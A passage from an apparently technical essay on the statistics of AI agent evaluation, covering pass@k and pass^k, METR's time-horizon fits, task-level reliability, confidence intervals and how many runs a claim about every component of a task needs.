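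Suppose the same 100 bugs are assigned again, but the evaluator chooses the job. Assume for simplicity that the system gets the same result wherever it had already chosen that job. If the evaluator assigns repairs, the 81 successes and nine failures recur, and the results on the other ten bugs are unknown, so the success rate for repairs could be anywhere from 81% to 91%. If the evaluator assigns tests, the four successes and six failures recur, and the results on the other 90 bugs are unknown, so the success rate for tests could be anywhere from 4% to 94%.

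The system succeeded in four of the ten runs where it tried to write a test. This doesn't narrow the range much, because it is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. The system may also have chosen to write tests only for the bugs it found hardest to repair, in which case it might do much better on the others. Or it may have chosen the bugs that looked easiest to test, in which case it would do worse on the others.

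A second example shows that a system can succeed reliably in the free test without being reliable at either job. Suppose half the bugs are in code that the system can edit but can't run, so it can repair them but can't write a working test. The other half are in code that it can run but can't edit, so it can write a test but can't make a repair. In each half, the system succeeds 90% of the time at the job it can do and never at the other. If it always picks the job it can do, it succeeds on 90% of all the bugs. If the evaluator assigns the same job for every bug, it succeeds on 45%, whether that job is repairing or writing tests.

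As with Kenny's cards, the claim about "A or B" is true at 80%, although the claims about A and about B are both false. Kenny needed no skill, since any card would do, but this system has to recognise which job is possible. If it chose at random, it would succeed only 45% of the time. To reach 80%, it has to choose correctly for about 89% of the bugs. It could also reach 90% without choosing well by trying a repair first and switching to a test whenever the repair fails, as long as it notices every failure and has enough tokens left.

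More generally, let a and b be the success rates when the evaluator assigns A and B. Assume that a system free to choose picks one job per run and does it as well as if the evaluator had assigned it. At best, it picks a job that would succeed whenever there is one, so it fails only when both jobs would fail. At worst, it picks a job that would fail whenever there is one, so it succeeds only when both would succeed. Its success rate in the free test therefore lies between max{0, a + b − 1} and min{1, a + b}. If both assigned rates are 85%, it could be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

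Letting a system choose between tasks can therefore hide an ability. Suppose a system repairs 90% of bugs and writes a working test for 40% when the evaluator assigns each job. If the system chooses for itself and picks tests nine times out of ten, regardless of the bug, it will succeed in only 45% of runs. Someone who saw only that result could not tell that the system is good at repairs.

Assigned tests can also miss an ability, though probably less often. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, argue that someone can do a thing if trying some available action, possibly a different one, would result in their doing it. In one example from this debate, the wires of two lift buttons are crossed, so pressing "2" takes a passenger to the third floor and pressing "3" takes them to the second. The passenger can reach either floor, but only by pressing the button for the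 other. Similarly, a system that wrote a test whenever the prompt asked for a repair, and a repair whenever it asked for a test, would fail every run of both assigned tests, even though a user who had noticed the mix-up could get either job done.

Most users can't get around a limitation so easily. For example, a company that bans automatic changes to its code can only ask for tests. If it buys the system that scored 90% by always choosing the right job, and the company's bugs are the same mix as in the evaluation, it will get a working test for 45% of its bugs.

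## What a pooled score says about each task

A company that wants a system to write tests needs to know how well it does that task, but a published score usually averages over dozens or hundreds of tasks. How much you can infer from the average about any one task depends on how the successes are spread across the tasks. The evaluator can see the spread in the raw results, which form a grid with a row for each task and a column for each run.

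Suppose a system makes five runs at each of five bugs, with these results:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 100% |
| Bug 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 100% |
| Bug 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 80% |
| Bug 4 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 40% |
| Bug 5 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 0% |

The mean success rate is 64%, since 16 of the 25 runs succeeded. The system succeeded in at least 80% of runs on three of the five bugs (60%). It repaired four bugs (80%) at least once and two bugs (40%) every time. An evaluator could publish any of these four figures as the system's score for bug repair.

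Each figure leaves out information about the individual bugs. The mean would be the same if the successes were spread evenly over the bugs. The share of bugs repaired at least 80% of the time would be the same if the system had never repaired bug 4. Bug 4 counts the same as bug 1 in the number of bugs repaired at least once, and bug 3 counts the same as bug 5 in the number repaired every time. A user with bug 5 couldn't learn from any of these figures that retrying probably won't help.

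Run 3 at bug 1 and run 3 at bug 2 are separate attempts, so reordering the results within a row changes nothing. For the same reason, nobody can use this grid to check the joint reading for two bugs, which requires runs in which the system attempts both.

### Success at least once and success every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, credits pass^k to τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents handle refunds and bookings. For a single task with success rate p and independent runs,

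pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

These are the formulas for "or" and "and" with independent components, applied to repeated runs of one task. At a success rate of 80%, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%.

An evaluator who has recorded n runs with c successes can estimate both quantities by considering every possible choice of k runs from the n. Bug 4 has two successes in five runs, which gives ten possible pairs. Both runs succeed in one pair and both fail in three, so the estimates are 10% for pass^2 and 70% for pass@2. In general, with C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimates are

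pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Squaring the observed 40% would instead give 16% for pass^2. Squaring overestimates pass^2 on average, because a lucky result raises the square by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

The formulas also work backwards, from a published pass@k or pass^k to the success rate of a single run:

| Claim about one task | Success rate needed per run |
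|---|---|
| pass@10 above 50% | 6.7% |
| pass@10 above 80% | 14.9% |
| pass^10 above 50% | 93.3% |
| pass^10 above 80% | 97.8% |

The first row comes from solving 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, which gives p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10). "Above 50% in ten runs" can therefore describe a system that succeeds about once in 15 attempts or about 14 times in 15.

This conversion works for one task, but not for an average over tasks with different success rates. Suppose two systems each average 50% over ten bugs. One has a 50% chance of repairing each bug on any run, while the other always repairs five of them and never repairs the rest. The first system has an average pass@10 of 99.9% and an average pass^10 of 0.1%. The second averages 50% on both measures because its result on each bug is the same in every run.

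For any set of tasks with mean success rate m, the averages have these limits:

m ≤ average pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^k

m^k ≤ average pass^k ≤ m.

If all the tasks are equally hard for the system, the average pass@k is at its upper limit and the average pass^k is at its lower limit. If the system always succeeds at some tasks and never at the others, both averages equal m, the mean success rate per run. An average pass@10 of 50% is therefore consistent with a mean success rate per run anywhere from 6.7% to 50%.

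### What an average guarantees

A mean does put some limits on the success rates of individual tasks. Suppose n equally weighted tasks have a mean success rate of m, so that their rates add up to nm. The weakest task has the lowest possible rate when all the others are at 100%. Its rate is therefore at least

nm − (n − 1) = 1 − n(1 − m),

or zero if this is negative. With two tasks and a mean of 90%, the weaker task must be at 80% or more, so the pooled reading at 90% implies the each-task reading at 80%. With ten tasks, the same mean guarantees nothing about the weakest, which can be at zero. A mean over ten tasks would have to be 98% to guarantee 80% on every one.

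The mean can also guarantee that some share of the tasks reaches the threshold. Let q be the share of tasks with a success rate of at least t. Those tasks can be at 100% at most, and the others must be below t, so m can't exceed q + (1 − q)t. Rearranging gives

q ≥ (m − t) / (1 − t).

If the mean success rate is 90% and the threshold is 80%, more than half the tasks must reach the threshold. With ten tasks, that means at least six. If only five reached it, the other five would have to average at least 80% to keep the mean at 90%, which is impossible because each of them is below 80%.

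All three of these sets of ten tasks have a mean of 90%:

| Success rates | Tasks at 80% or more | Weakest task | Average pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks at 90% | 10 | 90% | 59% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 9 | 0% | 90% |
| Six at 100%, four at 75% | 6 | 75% | 69% |

A mean even slightly below the threshold doesn't guarantee that any task reaches it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that averaged 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They point out that this score doesn't support an informed estimate for a particular problem, even one known to be very easy. With that average, it's possible that no problem reaches a threshold of 80%, though at least about 60% of them must reach a threshold of 50%.

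The mean also limits the share of tasks that can reach a threshold t. If a share q reaches t, the mean m is at least qt, so q can't be more than m/t. A mean of 40% therefore rules out 80% success on more than half of the tasks, but it doesn't rule out perfect success on a few.

Many benchmarks contain unequal amounts of different kinds of work. If one kind makes up a share w of the tasks and the mean score over all tasks is m, the average score on that kind is at least 1 − (1 − m)/w. When half the tasks are repairs and half are writing tests, a mean of 90% guarantees an average of at least 80% on each. With 90 repairs and ten tests, a system could score 90% by making every repair and never writing a working test.

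### METR's time horizon

METR's tasks range from about a second to more than 20 hours of human work, so a plain average would depend heavily on how many short ones the suite happens to include. Its method replaces the average with a curve. For each model, METR fits

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^β),

where L is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. The fit chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one family doesn't dominate the result.

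When L = h, the formula gives 50%. It gives 80% when (L/h)^β = 1/4, so

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) reported METR's original time horizon estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These estimates imply a β of about 0.8. METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a revised suite, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14.

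A two-hour horizon could mean that a model can do half of all two-hour tasks, or that it succeeds in half of its runs at each one. METR says the truth is "somewhere in between". GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. On each of the others, it always succeeded or always failed.

The curve gives GPT-5 a success rate of about 58% at 90 minutes and 44% at three hours. If every task in that range had a success rate of 50%, six runs per task would give mixed results on 97% of the tasks, but only a third had mixed results. The fitted rate is therefore a reasonable estimate for a task picked at random from that range, but a poor one for most of the individual tasks. If GPT-5 has already failed twice at a particular two-hour task, its chance of success on the next run is probably much lower than 50%.

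The 80% horizon likewise doesn't mean that GPT-5 succeeds at each 25-minute task in four runs out of five. It isn't a separate measurement of performance on short tasks, because both horizons are calculated from the same h and β. Results on tasks of any length can therefore change either horizon.

METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by replacing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success in the data. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to just over two hours. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which brought the two horizons closer together. A METR researcher also notes that doing better on tasks where a model succeeds only 20% of the time can lower its 80% horizon.

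METR also tried about ten other ways of estimating the horizons from the same data. Reasonable choices of method changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information about a particular model. An evaluator who wants to claim 80% success on short repairs should measure the success rate on those repairs directly.

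A few tasks can also change a pooled score substantially. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference from its predecessor on those tasks came from four research-engineering problems, where the success rate had risen from between 0% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them. The gain seems real, but readers can't tell from the longer horizon alone that it was on a handful of optimisation problems.

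The horizon also depends on the kinds of work in the suite, which are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the model uses a computer by looking at the screen. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A model can therefore have a horizon of many hours on software tasks and still fail completely at a related job.

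### Lost tasks and lost runs

Retrying can help on tasks that a system fails in only some runs, but not on tasks that it fails in every run, so it is useful to count the two kinds separately.

Lee sorted results in this way for Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 jobs that use software such as calendars, shops and databases. The data cover 22 models with three runs per task. Of 2,286 model-task pairs, 12.5% succeeded every time, 65.0% failed every time, and 22.5% had mixed results. The overall success rate works out to about 24%. If every pair had a 24% chance of success on each run, about 1% would have succeeded three times and 54% would have had mixed results. The actual results were more consistent across runs partly because the models differ, not only because the tasks do.

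Lee argues that the mixed pairs are failures of reliability, since the same model can do the same task. To find out what goes wrong, he compared each model's successful and failed runs at the same task. Successful runs stuck somewhat more closely to the tools that most successful runs by other models had used. This difference became detectable only after the first half of a run, which suggests gradual drift rather than one bad early decision. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had drifted furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

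Three runs per task sort the tasks only roughly. If the true success rate on a task is 80%, there is a 51% chance that all three runs succeed, and if it is 20%, there is the same chance that all three fail. Some of the 65% of tasks that always failed would probably have moved to the mixed group with more runs.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, use the same idea to test what happens when a task's environment becomes harder to work in. They added as many as four hazards to tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as a message from someone other than the user asking for a change, or an error that doesn't show whether a payment went through. For each of the 13 models that attempted every task four times, they report a range from the share of tasks the model solved on every attempt to the share it solved at least once.

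The hazards lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate from 92.5% to 29.5%. With all hazards present, the model solved 44% of tasks at least once in four attempts (pass@4). The share it solved in all four attempts (pass^4) was 27 points lower, or about 17%. If it had succeeded 29.5% of the time at every task, those shares would have been 75% and less than 1%. Its successes were therefore heavily concentrated in certain tasks, and retrying helped much less than the average would suggest.

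Lia and Dipta call it a capability loss when a model no longer solves a task on any attempt, and a reliability loss when it still solves the task on some attempts but not all. All 13 models had larger capability losses than reliability losses. Twelve of them did worse on the best of four attempts with the hazards than on a single attempt without them.

The labels depend on the number of attempts. If a model's success rate on a task drops from 100% to 10%, it has a 66% chance of failing all four attempts, and Lia and Dipta would then count the task as a lost capability. With twenty attempts, the model would probably succeed at least once. As attempts are added, the ceiling can only rise and the floor can only fall, so bands are comparable only if they come from the same number of attempts. The ceiling also doesn't quite measure capability, at least on Harding and Sharadin's definition, because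 one success in four attempts may be luck.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure consistency separately from the success rate. They ran each of 15 models five times on each task and scored each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. A model's outcome consistency is its average score over all tasks. For the five bugs in the grid, it is 0.68.

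A system that never repairs anything has a perfect consistency of 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. If we treat the observed shares as the true rates, average pass^2 equals m − (1 − C)/4, where m is the mean success rate and C is the consistency. For the grid, this is 0.64 − 0.08, or 56%, whereas squaring the mean would give 41%.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be right, but smaller models also fail more tasks on every run, and each of those tasks gets a perfect consistency score. The measure can't exclude this as the explanation.

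Rabanser and colleagues also asked models for a confidence estimate after each task, to test whether they could detect their own failures. A model that always reports 80% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which tasks it failed. The researchers therefore measured discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate successes from failures. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Discrimination is arguably more valuable than calibration to a user with a pooled score, because estimates that discriminate well show which results to check.

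A row of failures may also mean that the task is faulty. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, correct solutions are marked as failures every time, so a model that can do the task gets the same row of failures as one that can't.

### Predicting success task by task

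A user's own task is usually not in the benchmark. Estimating the system's success rate on it requires knowing which features make a task hard for that system. Voudouris and colleagues asked evaluators to choose such features in advance, and Zhou and colleagues list 18.

Their method, ADeLe, rates each question's demands on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. The scales cover areas of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and properties such as how unusual the question is. A question about what a person falsely believes might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model used written rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and plotted how each model's success rate fell as each demand rose. This gives every model an ability profile on the same scales.

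If a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0, we would predict that the model fails, because the question demands more of the second ability than the model has. Comparing averages would instead predict success, because the model's average level is higher than the question's average demand. To make actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model on the demand ratings. This statistical model predicted success on individual questions better than methods that learned directly from the text, especially on benchmarks it hadn't seen.

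One scale, volume, deals with compound tasks. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, although it doesn't require more mathematical ability. Zhou and colleagues warn that benchmark designers often make questions harder this way, and that the resulting scores underestimate the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

The study appeared in Nature in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). It offers an explanation for some of the disagreement over whether AI systems can reason. Benchmarks demand different levels of reasoning, so the same model can do well on one and badly on another. Both averages are correct, but "80% on reasoning tasks" means little unless the reader knows what levels of reasoning those tasks demanded.

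An ability profile predicts a system's success on a task rather than measuring it. If two bugs have the same ratings on all 18 scales, the statistical model must predict the same success rate for both, even if the system always repairs one and never the other. Zhou and colleagues worked with existing benchmarks and regard interactive evaluation as a further step, so it is not yet known how well the scales predict success in a long repair job with tools and retries.

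### When results on other tasks count as evidence

An evaluator may have only a few runs of the task of interest but many of similar tasks. A hierarchical model can combine them, which statisticians call borrowing strength. The model treats the tasks' success rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution and the individual rates together. The estimate for a task usually falls between its own observed success rate and the group average, and it moves closer to the observed rate as the number of runs of that task grows.

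For example, suppose a system's success rates on similar bugs cluster around 80%, closely enough that the group counts as ten extra runs with eight successes. If a new bug has two successes in five runs, its estimated success rate is (8 + 2)/(10 + 5), or 67%, instead of 40%. If it had 40 successes in 100 runs, the other bugs would raise the estimate only from 40% to 44%.

The shape of the distribution matters as much as its average. Suppose that in a group like GPT-5's two-hour tasks, a third always succeed, a third always fail, and a third succeed half the time. If a new task from this group succeeds in both of its first two runs, there is an 80% chance that it is one that always succeeds. Without the other tasks, two successes would be weak evidence of this, since a task with a 50% success rate produces them a quarter of the time. Assuming a single cluster around 50% would instead pull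 the estimate towards 50%, which is the success rate of only a third of these tasks.

Borrowing from other tasks' results is reasonable if the evaluator, before seeing the results, had no reason to expect the task to be harder or easier than the rest of the group. If there was a reason, the statistical model has to include it. In the set of 90 repairs and ten tests, a model that treats all 100 tasks as alike will pull the estimates for the tests towards the success rate for repairs, which will make the claim about each task look better supported than it is. A model with a separate average for each kind of work avoids this, while still using results from the other tests to estimate the success rate on each one.

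The evaluator can also check how well the model predicts results on some tasks from results on others. METR did this by leaving out one family of tasks at a time. Someone interested in test writing could do the same with test-writing tasks that already have many runs. If the predicted rates match the observed ones, including near 80%, the evaluator can reasonably rely on the model for similar tasks with fewer runs. For a task with no runs at all, the model can only estimate what is typical for tasks of its kind.

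Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, borrow across models as well as tasks. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model j succeeds at task i is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the task's difficulty, and aᵢ is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Liu and colleagues could estimate all three even though only 51% of the cells in their grid of models and tasks had results. The estimated difficulties correlated closely with the logarithm of human working time (R² = 0.81), so the method can estimate how long a person would need for a task that nobody has timed.

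That is good evidence about the tasks but much weaker evidence about one system's success at one component. The method assumes each system has a single ability, so it predicts the same success rate at every task for two systems with equal ability. It would overestimate success at tests for a system that is unusually good at repairs and unusually bad at tests. It can't show whether a system has such a gap, because it assumes there is none.

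Liu and colleagues also reduced METR's repeated runs to one result per model and task, which counts as a success if at least half the runs succeeded. A system that repairs a bug in half its runs therefore gets the same result as one that always repairs it. For these tasks, a predicted probability of 80% is the chance that the system succeeds in at least half its runs, rather than an 80% success rate.

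Borrowing helps least with exceptions. It usually reduces the average error over a group of tasks, but it does so by pulling unusual results towards the group, including those that really are unusual. If no model has ever succeeded at a task, we can learn little about it by comparing models. Liu and colleagues excluded such tasks from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, because they couldn't estimate the difficulty reliably. The only way to learn more about those tasks is to run them again, with stronger systems or in a better setup.

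## How many runs a claim about every component needs

A system that repairs a bug exactly 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding in all of five runs. Five straight successes are therefore weak evidence that a success rate is above 80%. To make that claim with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs a result that a system at or below 80% would produce at most 5% of the time.

With independent runs, the chance of n straight successes (pass^n) is tⁿ at the threshold and lower for a weaker system. An evaluator who makes the claim only after n straight successes therefore needs

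tⁿ ≤ 0.05.

At 80%, 13 runs are not quite enough, since 0.8¹³ is 5.5%, but 14 are, since 0.8¹⁴ is 4.4%.

| Threshold | Straight successes needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

For high thresholds, n is roughly 3/(1 − t), so halving the permitted failure rate doubles the number of runs. The 95% is how often the rule avoids a false claim, not the probability that this particular system is above 80%. That probability also depends on how plausible such a success rate was before the test.

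A rule that allows no failures rejects many good systems. One with a true rate of 90% succeeds in 14 runs out of 14 only 23% of the time. Allowing some failures helps, but it takes more runs to keep the same protection against a false claim:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed for a claim above 80% | Chance that a system at 90% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 23% |
| 1 | 22 | 34% |
| 2 | 30 | 41% |
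| 3 | 37 | 49% |
| 11 | 88 | 83% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before starting. Suppose someone plans 14 runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 22 runs to try to pass under the second row. A system whose true success rate is exactly 80% then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises to 7%.

### Intervals for a few runs

Most records include failures, and an interval describes such records better than a pass or fail verdict. The earlier range of 7% to 65% for three successes in ten runs comes from the exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The lower end is the true success rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. For six successes in ten, the method gives 26% to 88%.

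In AISI's simulated network attack, the newer of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs and the older finished three of ten. If both had the same true rate, nine successes in 20 runs would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. Six in ten also isn't enough to show that the newer version's true rate is above 50%, or to rule out a rate above 80%.

These intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side, whereas the rule of 14 puts the whole 5% on one side, because only an overestimate would make the claim false. An evaluator who requires the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval to exceed 80% needs 17 straight successes.

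Many evaluation reports use a simpler formula based on the central limit theorem: the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. After 14 successes in 14 runs, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, found such intervals on a 20-question test of tool use, along with others that extended below 0% or above 100%. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

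They recommend either the Wilson interval, a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. They consider the exact method too conservative because its intervals are wider than necessary. This is good advice for describing an estimate, but it may not suit a pass mark. The lower end of a one-sided 95% Wilson interval exceeds 80% after only 11 straight successes, which a system with a true rate of exactly 80% achieves 8.6% of the time, above the intended 5%. The simulations drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100% and measured the intervals' average performance. The exact method limits the error at every rate, including the threshold, where a false claim is most likely.

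### Claims about every component

The number of runs needed for a claim about repairs (A) and tests (B) depends on which reading the evaluator wants to support. If the system attempts both tasks in each of 14 runs and always succeeds at both, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds at both together more than 80% of the time (the joint reading), and therefore at each task more than 80% of the time (the each-task reading). Seven separate repairs and seven separate tests, all successful, support only the claim that the average of the two success rates is more than 80% (the pooled reading). They support that claim because the product of two rates is never more than the square of their average, so if the average is 80% or less, the chance of 14 successes is at most 4.4%. To support the each-task reading from separate runs, the evaluator needs 14 successes at each task, or 28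 in all.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, showed that when a claim requires passing both of two tests, neither test needs a stricter standard than it would alone, even though there are two chances of error. His example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property at the ordinary 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

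If the claim about every component is false, at least one component is below the threshold. The evaluator makes the false claim only if that component passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time, however the others do. This holds even if the components aren't independent, which helps because nobody has a good model of how failures at repairs and tests are related. The risk is highest when one component is just below the threshold and all the others are nearly perfect. If several are below it, the evaluator makes the false claim only if they all pass by luck.

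This protection makes the test hard to pass even when every component's true success rate is above 80%. Three independent components with true rates of 90% all succeed in 14 out of 14 runs only about 1% of the time. If each component gets 88 runs and is allowed up to 11 failures, all three pass about 58% of the time. Passing is harder with more components. A system with a true rate of 99% on each of 20 components has to succeed 280 times in a row, which it does 6% of the time. Failing this test is therefore poor evidence that any component is below 80%. For example, a component with 13 successes in 14 runs fails, but the exact confidence interval for its success rate extends from 66% to almost 100%.

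In *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, Saikali and Berger (1998) acknowledge that tests of this kind often have poor power, meaning they miss many true claims. They offer alternatives for two independent components that also keep the error at 5%. Each component gets a p-value, the probability of a result at least as good if its true value were exactly at the threshold. The ordinary test requires both p-values to be at most 0.05. One alternative also passes the pair if both p-values lie between 0.05 and 0.10, or both between 0.10 and 0.15, and so on up to 0.5.

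This method passes more good products, but p-values of 0.07 and 0.08 pass while 0.01 and 0.08 fail, so better evidence about one component can make the claim fail. A pair at 0.47 and 0.48 passes with almost no evidence for either, which would be hard to defend to a buyer. The method also assumes continuous measurements, so its 5% guarantee doesn't hold for counts of successes in a few runs. Berger's original test is the most powerful test in which better results never hurt, so an evaluator who wants to miss fewer true claims should normally make more runs.

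### Claims about some component

Claiming that at least one component exceeds the threshold does require a correction. Suppose 20 independent components all have true success rates of exactly 80%, and the evaluator runs each one 14 times. Each component has a 4.4% chance of a perfect record, so there is a 59% chance that at least one will have a perfect record and the evaluator will wrongly report that its success rate is above 80%.

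Bonferroni's correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 components, each test may be wrong 0.25% of the time, so each component needs 27 straight successes to pass an 80% threshold. The chance of at least one false pass can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays below 5% even if the components are related.

| Components tested | Straight successes needed to name one as above 80% |
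|---|---|
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 17 |
| 5 | 21 |
| 20 | 27 |
| 100 | 35 |

The required number of runs grows slowly because each additional success multiplies the chance of a false pass by 0.8. But many good components still fail the requirement, since a component with a true success rate of 90% succeeds 27 times in a row only 6% of the time.

In lecture notes from Purdue University, a union-intersection test, the counterpart of Berger's test, is one that succeeds if any of its parts does. The usual two-sided t test is an example, because it rejects a proposed average if the data are too high or too low.

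There is more disagreement about whether the evaluator also needs the correction when naming the components that pass. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) accepts a correction for the claim that at least one of several effects exists, but rejects it for separate conclusions about individual effects, even when they come from the same data. This seems right for a customer who had already decided to buy a system for writing tests and looks up only that result, because the 19 other results don't make a false pass on that component more likely.

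This standard seems wrong for a report that lists only the components that passed. If all 20 were at exactly 80%, the list would contain almost one false entry on average, and readers couldn't tell how many components were left out. If the report gives all 20 results, including the failures, readers can apply whichever standard fits their question.

### More runs or more tasks

Fourteen straight successes on one bug show that the system repairs that bug more than 80% of the time, but they are very weak evidence about other bugs. To support a claim about a kind of bug, the evaluator should draw 14 bugs of that kind at random and run the system once on each. If all 14 runs succeed, the evaluator can conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, that the system would succeed on more than 80% of single runs at randomly chosen bugs of that kind.

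This is a claim about an average, and the system may still fail at some of the bugs every time. To show that it repairs more than 80% of the bugs with a success rate above 80% on each, the evaluator has to test many bugs repeatedly. Fourteen successful runs at each of 14 bugs are not quite enough. If exactly 80% of the bugs met the standard, the system would still occasionally succeed by luck in all 14 runs at one of the others, which would raise the chance of a perfect record to 5.1%. Fourteen successful runs at each of 15 bugs, or 210 runs in total, are enough.

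Repeating runs at the same tasks adds less information about the kind than the total number of runs suggests. With r runs at each of n randomly chosen tasks, the average is about as precise as it would be from

nr / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

runs at separate tasks. Here ρ is the correlation between two runs at the same task. It is 0 if every task has the same success rate, and 1 if each task always succeeds or always fails.

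In the earlier example resembling GPT-5's results near two hours, the model always succeeds at a third of the tasks, always fails at a third and succeeds half the time at the rest, so ρ is 2/3. Six runs at each of ten such tasks, 60 in all, therefore give about as much information about that kind of task as single runs at 14 different tasks. Even a million runs at each of the ten would give no more information than single runs at 15. An evaluator who can do 60 runs and wants to know about the kind of task should try 60 tasks once each, if that many exist.

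Benchmark results also depend on how the questions are worded. Jo and Wilson treat each benchmark question as two draws, one of a question and one of a phrasing. Benchmark writers usually write only one version of each question, and the same people tend to phrase all of them in a similar style. A benchmark with a hundred questions can therefore be a small sample of phrasings. Jo and Wilson propose testing several phrasings of each question and calculating the uncertainty with a clustered bootstrap. This method draws whole questions at random from the results many times, with replacement and with all their phrasings attached, and recalculates the average each time. The spread of the averages shows how much the result depends on which questions the benchmark includes.

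METR also resamples its data to get its error bars. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR blames part of that width on a shortage of long tasks, which more runs of the existing tasks wouldn't fix.

With few clusters, even a formula that allows for clustering can give intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found this problem with the standard correction when they simulated small samples of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. They recommend a simple hierarchical Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster.

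### Very high thresholds and faulty tasks

METR would want about 300 diverse tasks per band of task length for a 99% time horizon, which is close to the 299 straight successes in the table. Its original suite had only about 170 tasks across all lengths. The tasks have to be diverse because a failure that occurs in 1% of real work may come from a type of task that a narrow suite leaves out. Running 30 tasks ten times each would produce 300 results, but it could easily miss that type.

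A perfect system's chance of a flawless record shows why METR also wants far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty:

| Share of tasks that reject a correct answer | Chance that a perfect system succeeds at 299 tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
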